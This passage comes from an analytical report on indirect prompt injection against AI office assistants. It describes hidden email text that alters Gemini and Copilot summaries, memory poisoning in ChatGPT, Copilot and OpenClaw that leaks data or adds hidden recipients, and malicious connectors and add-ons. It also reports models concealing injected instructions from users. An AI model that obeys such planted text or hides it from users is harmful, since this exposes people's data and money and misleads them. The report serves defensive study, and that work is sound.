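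The recipient saw an ordinary message, but when they clicked "summarize this email", Gemini also read the hidden text and added a warning to the summary. In the example TechBriefly (2025) describes, the warning said that someone had compromised the user's Gmail password and gave a support phone number. The attacker could answer calls to that number and ask for the password.

The email needed no link or attachment, so filters that inspect those had nothing to examine. The attack worked because Gmail's display hid the text, as the formatting specified, but the summary feature still passed it to the model. Google told reporters that it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of the attack in real use.

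The security firm Permiso found a similar flaw in Microsoft's products. In Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, the researchers added hostile text to an email and asked Copilot for a summary in three places. Copilot refused when the text was short and obvious. With a longer, more realistic email, the results depended on where the user asked:

| Where the user asked for a summary | What Copilot did with the longer email |
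|---|---|
| "Summarize" button in Outlook | Usually gave a normal summary, sometimes with traces of the attacker's text |
| Copilot chat pane in Outlook | Mostly ignored the text or refused, but obeyed it in some email programs |
| Copilot in Teams | Gave a normal summary and added the attacker's text at the end |

Users would probably think of all three as the same assistant. If the assistant in Outlook would not summarise an email, someone might ask in Teams instead and get an answer containing a false security alert. An employer that tested only the Outlook button would misjudge the risk.

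Permiso also made Copilot look up recent Teams messages and put their content into the attacker's link. A user who clicked the link in the alert to secure their account would also send the messages to the attacker. Permiso observed Copilot retrieving the messages and building the link, but inferred that a click would send them. The company says success also depends on the user's permissions and the employer's other controls, such as link scanning.

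Permiso reported the flaw on 23 January 2026, and Microsoft reproduced it five days later. Microsoft traced part of the problem to the way some email programs displayed content and handled links, and finished its fixes on 11 March. It then published the flaw as CVE-2026-26133.

### False amounts and dates

In a summary of a supplier's email, a wrong invoice amount would look less odd than a security alert. Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, tested this kind of manipulation for the security firm Forcepoint in August 2026. He built an email summariser as an Outlook add-in using Claude Haiku 4.5, and set the success criteria before running the test. He gave the summariser two emails that looked almost identical to a human reader. One contained hidden text with a different amount and date, and nearly half of the characters that reached the model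 were invisible to the recipient.

| What the summary said | Clean email | Email with hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| False amount of €46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False date and time | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Genuine contact's name | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Genuine deadline | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The false amount was more than five times the real one. Gibney's summaries did not mix the two versions or mention a contradiction, because the hidden text described the visible email as an outdated draft and included an instruction not to mention it. The summaries contained only one set of figures, whereas the user could see two conflicting sets in the failed version of RoyChowdhury and colleagues' attack on Copilot.

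The ten-out-of-ten result is limited evidence because Gibney used a single email and set the model's randomness to zero, which made the ten runs close to one run repeated. He also left out every recommended safeguard and describes this setup as the most vulnerable way to build such a system. ReversingLabs, another security firm, reports him as saying that the attack succeeds reliably in production conditions. His experiment does not support that claim, because it tested only an unprotected summariser, not Copilot, Gemini or any other commercial product.

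In Forcepoint's next study, *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, Ahmed (2026) reports that forged messages in an email thread could change a summary without hidden text or wording that resembled a command. Long emails often quote earlier replies, and the sender can write or alter those quotations. A reader may know that the finance director never sent the quoted message, but the summariser has only the thread as evidence. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs a security project on generative AI at the non-profit OWASP, told ReversingLabs that it is easier to detect text hidden from the reader than to recognise a malicious instruction. His point applies to Gibney's first attack, but a check for hidden text would miss a forged reply in plain view.

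Fraudsters could use either method to change a payment's destination as well as its size. The security firm Barracuda describes an invoice email containing hidden instructions for the assistant to add an urgent change to a vendor's payment details, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*.

### Why the assistant's wording may carry more weight

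A stranger might email a finance manager to say that the manager's account is at risk and give a number to call. In the email itself, the manager can see an unfamiliar address, any mistakes in the layout, and perhaps a banner marking the message as external. When an assistant repeats the warning in a summary, those signs disappear. The warning appears in clean formatting, in a panel the employer provided, next to other summary text that may be correct.

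Microsoft and Google also send their customers real security alerts, so a notice about a suspicious sign-in looks normal in their software. Greshake et al. worry that people trust a claim more when their own software presents it, and Permiso and Nassi et al. share that worry. It is plausible, but neither Permiso nor Nassi et al. measured the effect. Their tests recorded what an assistant displayed, not whether anyone believed it.

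The effect could be smaller than Permiso expects. Some people distrust AI summaries, and Permiso itself notes that people have ignored frightening warnings in emails for decades. To measure the effect, researchers could randomly assign people to see the same warning in either an email or a summary, and count how many call the number it gives. They would also need a group that sees a genuine alert, to tell whether people are recognising false warnings or ignoring all of them.

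A survey by the security firm Menlo, as quoted by TechRadar, found that 36% of consumers had given AI agents access to their email, 27% to their calendars and 20% to their financial accounts. People seem to distinguish between kinds of access, and may consider a mailbox less sensitive than a bank account even though it often receives the bank's password resets. This is only indirect evidence about trust, because giving an agent access is different from believing its summaries, and the survey did not test whether users check what an agent tells them.

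### What a careful user could check

Opening the original email is the obvious way to check a summary, but how much it helps depends on the attack:

| Attack | What the summary contains | What the original email shows |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, 2025 | A password warning and a phone number | An ordinary email with no warning |
| Copilot, 2026 | A security alert with a link | An ordinary email with no alert |
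| Forcepoint, hidden text | A false amount and date | The correct amount and date |
| Forcepoint, forged thread in plain view | Details from the forged messages | The same forged messages |

The original email plainly contradicts the summary only in the third case. In the first two, a user who finds no warning in the email might conclude that the warning came from Google or Microsoft, which would make it more convincing. In the last, the email appears to confirm the summary. Forcepoint also tested a version with 30 blank lines, which a reader would have to scroll past to find the forged text.

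Checking a summary against every original email also uses up most of the time the summary was meant to save. A user might reasonably check only the emails that involve money or passwords, but the attacker's text can influence which emails the summary presents as important.

Approval prompts give users another chance to notice an attack, but these cases provide little evidence about how well people use them, because the attacks mostly avoided them. Cowork did not ask before messaging its user, Manus gave its warning after the code had run, and Miggo's attack created the event without the user's involvement.

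When a confirmation prompt does appear, its wording limits what the user can learn from it. "Create this event?" would reveal Miggo's attack only if the prompt also showed the event's description and the user read it. "Send this message to yourself?" would seem harmless even to an attentive Cowork user unless the prompt also mentioned the outside image. Nassi and colleagues excluded one safeguard, a countdown with a cancel button, from their estimate of the remaining risk because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack. But three of the five defences they included also rely on the user's confirmation, and their scores don't account for people who approve a request without reading it.

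## Tests and cases of lasting takeover through memory, custom agents and add-ons

Some assistants save notes about their users without asking, so an injected sentence can stay in memory after the user deletes the email that carried it. Custom agents, connectors and add-ons can last just as long, because the software reloads them each time someone uses it.

### How a note outlives the conversation

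OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own machine, keeps its memory in text files. According to The Hacker News, one file holds standing instructions and another holds what the agent has learned about its user. The agent loads the core files at the start of every session and can edit them, so anything the model writes there becomes part of its input in later sessions.

Suppose the finance manager asks such an agent to go through the morning's mail, and a stranger has written to say that a supplier has changed its bank account. If the agent saves the new account number as a fact about the supplier, the next session starts with the false number in the model's input. Like a summary, the note may leave out the email's warning signs, and it looks like the genuine notes around it. Under the information-flow rule, the note should keep the email's low trust level, but a plain text file doesn't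 record that level unless the developer adds a label.

A standing instruction can affect much more of what an assistant does than a false fact, which does damage only when its subject comes up. *ZoneClaw* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which an agent read its user's unread mail and updated its memory. The attacker's text claimed that a copy of all outgoing mail went to an outside address for audit purposes, and an unprotected agent saved this claim alongside three genuine notes. When the user asked the agent in a later session to write to Sarah, without mentioning other recipients, it followed the saved rule and added the attacker's address as a hidden recipient. In another run, a monitor checked the note before the agent saved it and let it through because keeping copies for an audit sounded reasonable.

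### ChatGPT's memory in 2024

When OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory, it switched the feature on by default. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, tested whether outside content could write to it. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* reports that a Google document and an uploaded image could both plant false memories, and that a web page sometimes could. Rehberger created dozens of false memories at once and found that an injection could also delete all the genuine ones. ChatGPT displayed "Memory updated", which a user could click to see what had changed.

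Rehberger reported this in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security flaw. In June he sent OpenAI a more damaging version, which Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes. A web page planted an instruction in a user's ChatGPT memory. In every later conversation, ChatGPT's Mac app requested an invisible image from Rehberger's server, and the image's address contained the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies.

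OpenAI had introduced a check for such addresses in December 2023, but only in the web version of ChatGPT. It fixed the Mac app in September 2024. The fix stopped the data from being sent out, but a website or document could still write to ChatGPT's memory.

Separating the model that reads web pages from the model that controls memory did not solve the problem in ChatGPT either. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how researchers got the web-reading model to include instructions in its answer, which the main model followed, changing the memory. OpenAI had not fixed this when Tenable published. In 2025 Rehberger also planted lasting memories in Gemini by getting past Google's limits on using sensitive tools while processing outside documents, according to OODA Loop's *New hack uses prompt injection to corrupt Gemini’s long-term memory*. Radware's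 *ZombieAgent* describes a planted memory that made ChatGPT carry out the attacker's task before answering each question.

These were all researchers' demonstrations, but Microsoft has since found companies planting recommendations for themselves in assistants' memories.

### A planted memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft added long-term memory to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 and also turned it on by default. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger shows how a document could exploit it. The user uploaded what looked like a biography of Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. Copilot gave a normal summary and asked whether it had been helpful. Answering either yes or no triggered an instruction, hidden in the document, to save a memory. Nassi and colleagues had used the same kind of delayed trigger against Gemini.

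From then on, when the user mentioned a password or code in a new conversation, Copilot produced a small web page that requested a font from Rehberger's server, with the secret in the font's address. Copilot's content security policy was looser for fonts than for images. An attentive user might have noticed the small "Memory updated" line that appeared when Copilot saved the note, or the unexpected page preview that appeared when it leaked a secret.

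Microsoft told Rehberger in December 2025 that it had fixed the memory flaw, and it closed the font route on 5 March 2026, nearly five months after his first report. He thinks Microsoft fixed the memory flaw through further model training and content filtering. If so, an attacker who finds better wording may get past the fix. Rehberger also notes that Copilot in Outlook had no memory when he last checked, so the risk varied between Copilot apps.

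Microsoft stated in its documentation in April 2026 that changes to Copilot's memory created no entries in Purview, the service where administrators search audit logs. A company could not use those logs, then, to find out when Copilot had saved a hostile note.

### MemGhost and the single email

Rehberger wrote his attacks by hand and could adjust them until they worked. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested a harder case, in which the attacker sends one email and never learns what the agent did with it. A tool they call MemGhost generated the emails.

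Each test had two sessions. In the first, the agent processed an inbox of ordinary emails and one hostile email meant to plant a false memory, such as that the user's daily limit on the payment service Zelle had risen to $10,000. The second session began without the email in the model's input, and the user asked a natural question related to the false memory. An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, its visible reply did not reveal the attempt, and the memory changed its behaviour in the second session.

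The researchers ran 56 such cases in two ways. In background use, a scheduler wakes the agent to check the mail, and the user may receive no message at all. In visible use, the user asks the agent to check the mail and reads its reply. The Claude models ran in an agent built with Anthropic's toolkit and the others in OpenClaw:

| Model | Success in background use | Success in visible use |
|---|---|---|
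| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

With GPT-5.4, the agent saved the false memory almost equally often in both settings (96.4% and 94.6%), but its replies exposed more attempts in visible use. MiniMax exposed most attempts because it printed its intermediate reasoning in the chat. Sonnet 4.6 saved fewer false memories when the user was present. Its reply revealed the attempt in at least 25 of the 27 visible runs in which it saved nothing, so the user would have learned of most failed attacks.

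Five blunt ways of asking an agent to silently save something never worked against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. As in Rahman and Kim's tests, resistance to crude wording was weak evidence of resistance to better wording. With GPT-5.4, MemGhost's emails also worked in 80% to 86% of background runs on two other agents and on a searchable memory database used instead of text files.

Zhang and colleagues then had the user ask the agent to report what it had checked and done. Success against GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw fell from 75.0% to 1.8%, or one case in 56, and against Sonnet 4.6 from 48.2% to 23.2%. They stress that some attacks stayed hidden, but the large drop seems at least as important, because asking takes the user almost no effort. However, the OpenClaw agent saved the false memory in 68% of cases, so the user would have had to read the report and then delete the memory. Asking also doesn't help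 with background runs that send no message.

The 87.5% figure depends partly on how the researchers chose their cases. They started with 200 candidate cases, put each false memory directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 that changed its behaviour as intended. The 56 test cases came from those 108. The figure therefore applies only to false memories already known to work on that model once saved, though an attacker could run the same check in advance.

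The tests also began with the email already in the inbox, so they did not measure how many messages a spam filter would stop. Zhang later told The Hacker News that the team had sent its emails between ordinary Gmail accounts and that OpenClaw still saved the false memory in more than half the cases. Google's filters stopped some versions. The July paper does not include this trial, and a company's mail filters may be stricter than a personal Gmail account's.

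OpenClaw's developers objected that they advise operators to use a separate agent, without memory or tools, to read untrusted mail and pass on only a summary. Zhang and colleagues did not test this setup. It would probably help, but Tenable's result with ChatGPT shows that an answer passed from one model to another can also carry an instruction. The paper also includes no tests of Copilot or Gemini in Workspace, which have different controls on what they save.

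### CoSnitch

Varonis found a way to combine a hostile link with connected accounts and lasting memory in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three flaws, which Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* lists under a single identifier, CVE-2026-24301.

As in Reprompt, the attack began with a link that contained a question. When the victim clicked it, Copilot opened in their signed-in browser and ran the question immediately, because an undocumented setting in the link removed the need to press Enter. The researchers had learned of the setting from Copilot's explanation of why such an attack was impossible.

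Copilot could then search any account the victim had connected, such as Gmail, Google Drive or OneDrive. In one test, it retrieved an email containing a password. The attacker's question made Copilot send data out by putting the data into a web address and fetching that address, as Copilot would to summarise a page. The question kept running even if the victim closed the tab.

The researchers demonstrated the memory flaw by a separate route. The victim asked Copilot to summarise a hostile web page, and Copilot returned a plausible summary while saving the page's hidden instruction to memory. One planted memory made Copilot tell the user that a known security flaw posed no risk.

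Such a memory survived a password change because Copilot kept it with the user's account and loaded it again when the user signed in with the new password. The attacker had never signed in, so the new password did not lock them out. Ending all open sessions and re-enrolling the device did not remove the memory either. Varonis calls it permanent, though the user could delete the memory in Copilot's settings.

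Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fixes eight months later, on 18 August 2026. That was about twice as long as Microsoft took to fix EchoLeak. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had used the attack. The flaw was in a consumer product, so although Varonis presents CoSnitch as a threat to enterprises, a company was exposed mainly through employees who had connected accounts containing work data.

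### Changing the software around the model

An attacker can also leave the memory alone and change an agent, connector or add-on. The model then doesn't have to mistake a stranger's text for an instruction, because the altered software does the harm itself or supplies the hostile instruction. One of these four cases is a researchers' demonstration, and the others are real incidents:

| Case | What the attacker controlled | Who was exposed | Confirmed harm | How it came to light |
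|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPhish, October 2025 (demonstration) | The sign-in step of a custom agent | People who follow a link and approve an app | None reported | Researchers built it |
| Fake Postmark connector, September 2025 | A tool for sending email | Users of version 1.0.16 or later | Code that copied outgoing mail, but no confirmed number of victims | A security firm's software flagged a change in behaviour |
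| AgreeTo, February 2026 | The web page that an Outlook add-in loaded | Outlook users who opened the add-in | More than 4,000 stolen logins | Researchers got into the attacker's collection channel |
| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | Instructions for a programming assistant | Programmers who installed one version | None, according to Amazon | Outside researchers alerted Amazon |

Copilot Studio lets customers build agents, which Microsoft hosts at a genuine Microsoft address. Datadog Security Labs used one in *CoPhish* (2025) to steal an access token, a string of characters that lets an app act for a user within agreed permissions. The victim opened the agent's page, which resembled Microsoft's Copilot, and clicked "Login". They then saw Microsoft's real consent screen, with a request to let an app read their mail, for example. If they accepted, the agent received the token, and its altered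 sign-in step forwarded it to the attacker. Because Microsoft's servers sent the token, the victim's web traffic showed no contact with the attacker.

An outsider could aim this technique at administrators who manage apps, because they can grant any app nearly any access to their own data. The attacker first needed an account in the same organisation to get an ordinary employee's mail, because the default rules were looser for internal apps. Microsoft was due to tighten those rules in late October 2025. Datadog reports no victims, although the headline of TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked* suggests that attacks were already under way. Microsoft acknowledged the technique and called it social engineering.

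Someone with editing rights could also tamper with a company's existing agent. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Microsoft's logs missed four kinds of change to agents. An editor could have removed an agent's sign-in requirement, switched off the recording of its conversations and published the altered agent without leaving the expected log entries. Microsoft repaired the logging in October, but from November Datadog again found two of the four kinds of change missing or recorded only sometimes. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it could not reproduce the problem.

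**The Postmark connector.** Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. Someone published a connector under its name on npm, a public library of software packages, to let AI assistants send email through the service. The first 15 versions worked properly. The next contained one extra line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the publisher's server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025. The security firm Koi discovered the change when its monitoring software flagged the new version.

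This had the same effect as the false audit rule in *ZoneClaw*, but the extra recipient was in the tool's code instead of the assistant's memory. The assistant called the tool to send an email and the tool reported success, but the model received no hostile text that it could have rejected. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package.

Koi estimated that 300 organisations were affected and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails leaked each day. It reached the first figure by assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each belonged to a separate organisation. ThaiCERT counts about 1,643 downloads in total. Neither figure measures how many people installed the hostile version and sent mail through it.

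**AgreeTo**, an Outlook add-in for sharing calendars, did not involve an AI assistant, but it shows how an approved add-on can become malicious without an update. Malwarebytes' *Outlook add-in goes rogue and steals 4,000 credentials and payment data* (2026) explains that an Outlook add-in is essentially a small file that points Outlook to a web address to load. After the developer abandoned AgreeTo, its address became available and an attacker claimed it. Outlook then displayed a fake Microsoft sign-in page in its sidebar, while the add-in remained in Microsoft's store.

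Koi recovered more than 4,000 stolen Microsoft logins, along with credit card numbers and answers to banks' security questions. The harm is better established than in the Postmark case because the researchers saw the stolen data. According to The Hacker News (2026), the add-in was last updated in December 2022, so a company that checked only for new versions would have seen no change.

**Amazon Q.** In July 2025, an attacker got hostile instructions into a released version of the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q, a programming assistant. The instructions were to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that a syntax error had stopped the code from running and that no customer resources were affected. It withdrew the version and issued a clean one. Amazon Q is not an office assistant, but the case shows that an attacker can deliver a prompt injection through a vendor's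 official update, which users have little reason to suspect.

### Removing a lasting compromise

Anyone who typed their password into AgreeTo's fake page needs to change it. Changing a password does not delete a planted memory or uninstall a connector, and an app may keep the access a user granted it.

To clean an assistant's memory, the user has to read the stored notes. Sri Lanka CERT advises Copilot users to do this periodically and to remove instructions they don't recognise. In OpenClaw, the check should cover the files of standing instructions and scheduled tasks as well as the notes about the user. Hostile notes may sound routine, as the audit rule did, so it is safer to check whether the user supplied each one. If nobody can tell, clearing the whole memory and re-entering the useful parts may be quicker than judging every line.

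Investigators should copy the notes before anyone deletes them, because the notes may be the only record of what the attacker wanted. They also need to find the email or document that the false note came from, since the assistant could save the note again if it rereads the same text. They need to separately check any payment or document that relied on the false note.

After an attack like CoPhish, an administrator has to revoke the stolen token and withdraw the app's permissions, then look at what the app did while it had access. Microsoft's audit logs record each time a user approves an app, so the administrator can search for other users who approved the same one. For a tampered company agent, the administrator should compare the sign-in step and sharing settings with a trusted copy. Because of the logging gaps, a log that shows no changes to them is weak evidence that nobody made any.

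An add-on has to be uninstalled from every machine that has it. The publisher of the fake Postmark connector deleted it from npm, but this did not remove the copies people had already installed. Koi and Postmark also advise customers to check their email logs and replace any passwords or keys sent by email while the connector was installed. Removal should come first, because a company that emails password reset links while the connector is still running may send them to the attacker too.

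A short test conversation cannot confirm that an assistant has not been poisoned. The memory Rehberger planted in Microsoft 365 Copilot made it leak data only when the user mentioned a password or code, so a tester who asked about anything else would have received a normal answer.

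## Attacks observed outside the laboratory

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were trying to plant advertising in the memories of real people's AI assistants.

### Businesses that plant recommendations

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens an assistant such as Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude with a request already filled in. On the sites Microsoft studied, the request produced a summary but also told the assistant to remember the site as a trusted source, or to recommend the company first. The assistant receives this text as the user's own request, as in Varonis's Reprompt attack. If the assistant saves the instruction, it will load it in later conversations as if the user had stated a preference.

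Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. They found about 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Some of the prompts put whole passages of marketing copy into memory. Free tools generate the buttons, so a site owner can add one by installing a plug-in. The count leaves out buttons whose links nobody emailed, so the true number is probably higher.

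Microsoft does not say clearly whether the attempts worked. It says that their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer occurred in Copilot. It does not say how many people clicked the links or how many memories changed, and the changes would have been hard for it to count because some links opened assistants run by other companies. Its example of serious harm is a hypothetical finance chief who signs a large cloud contract based on a planted recommendation.

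The study is still good evidence that people outside security research use this technique. A fraudster could use the same kind of link to plant false bank details for a supplier.

Some retellings reported the attempts as actual harm. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, classifies the finding as an incident in which harm occurred. It also gives the number of companies as over 50, which is apparently the number of prompts.

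### An email written for two readers

On 7 October 2026, the email security firm Barracuda described a phishing email aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the email looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge a sender's reputation.

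The recipient saw a password-protected attachment, with the password in the message. Barracuda says security filters can miss such attachments, which can lead to malware or a stolen password. The email also contained hidden text meant to make an AI assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent. Someone who had ignored the email might then open it because it appeared near the top of the assistant's summary.

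*Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) points out that the hidden text reaches the model only if the assistant's software extracts it from the email. An assistant that receives only the visible text would be unaffected.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Infosecurity Magazine does not mention any assistant following the hidden text. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. More such emails seem likely, since the hidden text takes a phisher almost no effort to add, and the attachment may still fool the recipient if the assistant ignores the text.

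### Injection tools for sale

Another email security firm, Proofpoint, reported in July 2026 that criminals were developing and advertising injection tools, according to Underhill's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools that sellers advertised on closed criminal forums, at prices starting around $150 a month. They produce hostile content in several formats:

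| Format | Where the tool puts the instruction | What the instruction is for |
|---|---|---|
| Email | White text on a white background | Uploading financial files |
| PDF | The file's internal code, or white text | Sending spreadsheets to the attacker |
| Calendar invitation | The meeting agenda | Uploading data, then deleting the instruction |
| Web page or advertisement | An image's description, or hidden text | Stealing passwords from local files |

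The calendar tool exploits the weakness that Nassi and colleagues demonstrated on Gemini a year earlier. In Proofpoint's example, the invitation appeared in the victim's calendar without the victim accepting it. The PDF passed a check on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products, because it contained no malicious code. But Proofpoint doubts an assistant would read the text in the part of the file where the tool put it, so the sellers may not have tested their product on a real assistant.

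Proofpoint calls these techniques experimental and says it had not seen them used regularly or at large scale. A seller who advertises a tool expects buyers, but the tool may not work.

The security firm Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). Combined mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol rose by 67%, but much of the rise could come from criminals discussing agents they use themselves. One forum member, for example, described using their own browser agent, rather than a hijacked assistant, to break into a company's account on Notion, an online workspace.

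### Injected text on the public web

Several teams searched the public web for injections in 2026. The web is much easier to search than private mailboxes, which is why Google started there. These studies differ in what they counted:

| Study | What the team searched | How it found injections | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Monthly archives of 2 to 3 billion pages | Known phrases, then Gemini, then human review | Malicious injections up 32% from November 2025 to February 2026 |
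| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses | 3,963 known phrases, then human review | Injections of all kinds on 9,676 pages |
| Unit 42 | Palo Alto Networks' own telemetry | Detections in that telemetry | 14.2% of injections aimed to destroy data |
| Forcepoint | Public websites | Known phrases | Ten examples, from harmless to fraudulent |

Google does not give the number or share of pages it judged malicious, so the absolute size of the 32% rise is unknown. Google found only a small number of injections meant to steal data, and the example it describes was a website author's experiment.

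In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) found real injections on about eight pages in every million, which is the best estimate of how common they are. They searched about half of the October 2025 archive from Common Crawl, the public collection that Google also used. Fewer than half of the 27,860 matches were real injections, and many of the others were tutorials and articles about prompt injection.

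Website operators had placed 81% of the injections on their own sites, often to keep AI systems from copying the content. Contributors, such as people posting job advertisements, had placed 18%, and users had left 2% (220 injections) in places such as comment sections. Someone who emails a hostile instruction to a company is most like these users, because both write in a space that belongs to someone else.

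The injections also rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing them. Compliance was highest, at 8%, when smaller models received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which helps a model tell a hidden comment from the main text.

### The same text as prank or weapon

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, concludes that criminals are using web-based injection in attacks. Google examined similar material but mostly found individual website authors who seemed to be running experiments or pranks.

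Part of the disagreement comes from how Unit 42 rates severity. It goes by what the writer of an injection intended, because defenders can rarely see whether the injection worked. Unit 42 therefore rates a hidden comment telling an AI reader to delete its database as "critical", even if a web developer wrote it as a joke and no assistant ever obeyed it. The most common aim, at 28.6% of the injections Unit 42 detected, was to make the model produce irrelevant output. Another 9.5% tried to get harmful content past an AI moderator. These percentages don't show how many pages contain an injection.

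Stronger evidence of criminal use comes from a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that Unit 42 reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 attempts, hidden in several ways, to make an AI system approve the advertisement. The scammer stood to earn money if the advertisement ran, so the attempts were not a prank. However, Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against an ad-checking system in use.

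Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten examples from Forcepoint, including an instruction for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 found a similar instruction for the same amount, possibly the same text. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, and takes this as a sign of organised tooling.

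In July 2026, the security firm Zscaler reported a website offering a fake software library, with hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. In a closed test, four of 26 models paid, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. Zscaler also looked for signs that the attack had made money. The attacker's real wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested.

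### Attempts, manipulation and losses

These cases can be graded by what the evidence shows. In an attempt, someone deployed hostile text. In a successful manipulation, a real user's assistant followed that text. In a confirmed loss, a victim lost data or money as a result.

| Case | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Summarize with AI" links | Attempt | Microsoft gives no number of changed memories |
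| Phishing email for two readers | Attempt | No report of an assistant that followed it |
| Tools on criminal forums | Preparation for an attempt | Advertisements and tests only |
| Scam advertisement | Attempt | No confirmed success against a working ad checker |
| Fake software library | Attempt | Models paid in Zscaler's test, but the wallet shows no matching payment |
| Freysa, November 2024 | Confirmed loss of $47,000 | The attacker talked to the agent directly, and it was not an office assistant |

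Some of the add-on incidents, such as AgreeTo, did more damage, but not by hijacking a model.

Neither these reports nor the disclosures of product flaws published up to December 2026 identify an organisation that lost data or money because its office assistant followed instructions in an outsider's text. The links Microsoft studied may well have changed some stored memories, since the technique worked on some assistants, but nobody has published a confirmed example.

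### Whose records were searched

Disclosures of product flaws often include a statement that nobody has seen the flaw exploited. How much this means depends on who is making the statement and what they could have seen:

| Who makes the statement | What they can search | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who found the flaw | Their own test accounts and any customers they monitor | Everyone else's accounts |
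| The vendor | Records on its own servers | Anything it did not record or no longer keeps |
| A customer | Its network traffic and audit logs | Requests that the vendor's servers sent |

Cato's statement that it knew of no customers affected by ReLeak is therefore weak evidence. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is stronger, because Microsoft could search its own servers.

Customers would struggle to detect such a theft themselves, because most of the Copilot attack chains described earlier sent the data out through Microsoft's servers. Most companies cannot block Microsoft's domains or treat traffic to them as suspicious, because their staff use those domains all day.

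Microsoft's Purview audit log records who used Copilot, when, in which app, and which files it drew on. The wording of the request and the answer is stored separately. The log could show an investigator that Copilot had read a stranger's email and a salary file in the same minute, but this also happens when a finance manager asks for a summary of the morning's mail. To recognise a theft, the investigator would have to find the hostile email, read the conversation and connect both to a request recorded on Microsoft's servers.

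The log has also had gaps. In August 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio reported that if a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, the log might not show that Copilot had read the file. Microsoft has since fixed this. In attacks like EchoLeak, the hostile email contained instructions for Copilot not to mention it. If leaving out the link also left out the log entry, those instructions may have hidden the email from investigators as well as from the user. Datadog found other entries missing from the logs for custom agents, and as of April 2026 changes to Copilot's memory created no log entries.

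### How much silence can hide

A simple calculation shows what the lack of confirmed cases can and cannot rule out. Suppose N organisations have lost data through an assistant, and each loss has a probability d of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that none becomes public is

(1 − d)^N.

If the chance d that a theft becomes public is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 thefts would all stay hidden, but almost no chance that 1,000 would. If d is 20%, ten thefts would probably produce at least one public case. Nobody knows d, but it is probably very low for an attack that leaves so few traces. If d is 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 thefts would all stay hidden.

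Attacks with more victims are also more likely to be detected. An attacker who sends the same email to thousands of companies leaves copies in many mail filters, where firms such as Barracuda can find them, while an email sent only to one finance manager leaves one copy, which the assistant may be able to delete. The absence of reports is therefore better evidence against a mass campaign than against a few targeted thefts.

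### Crude attempts and elaborate research

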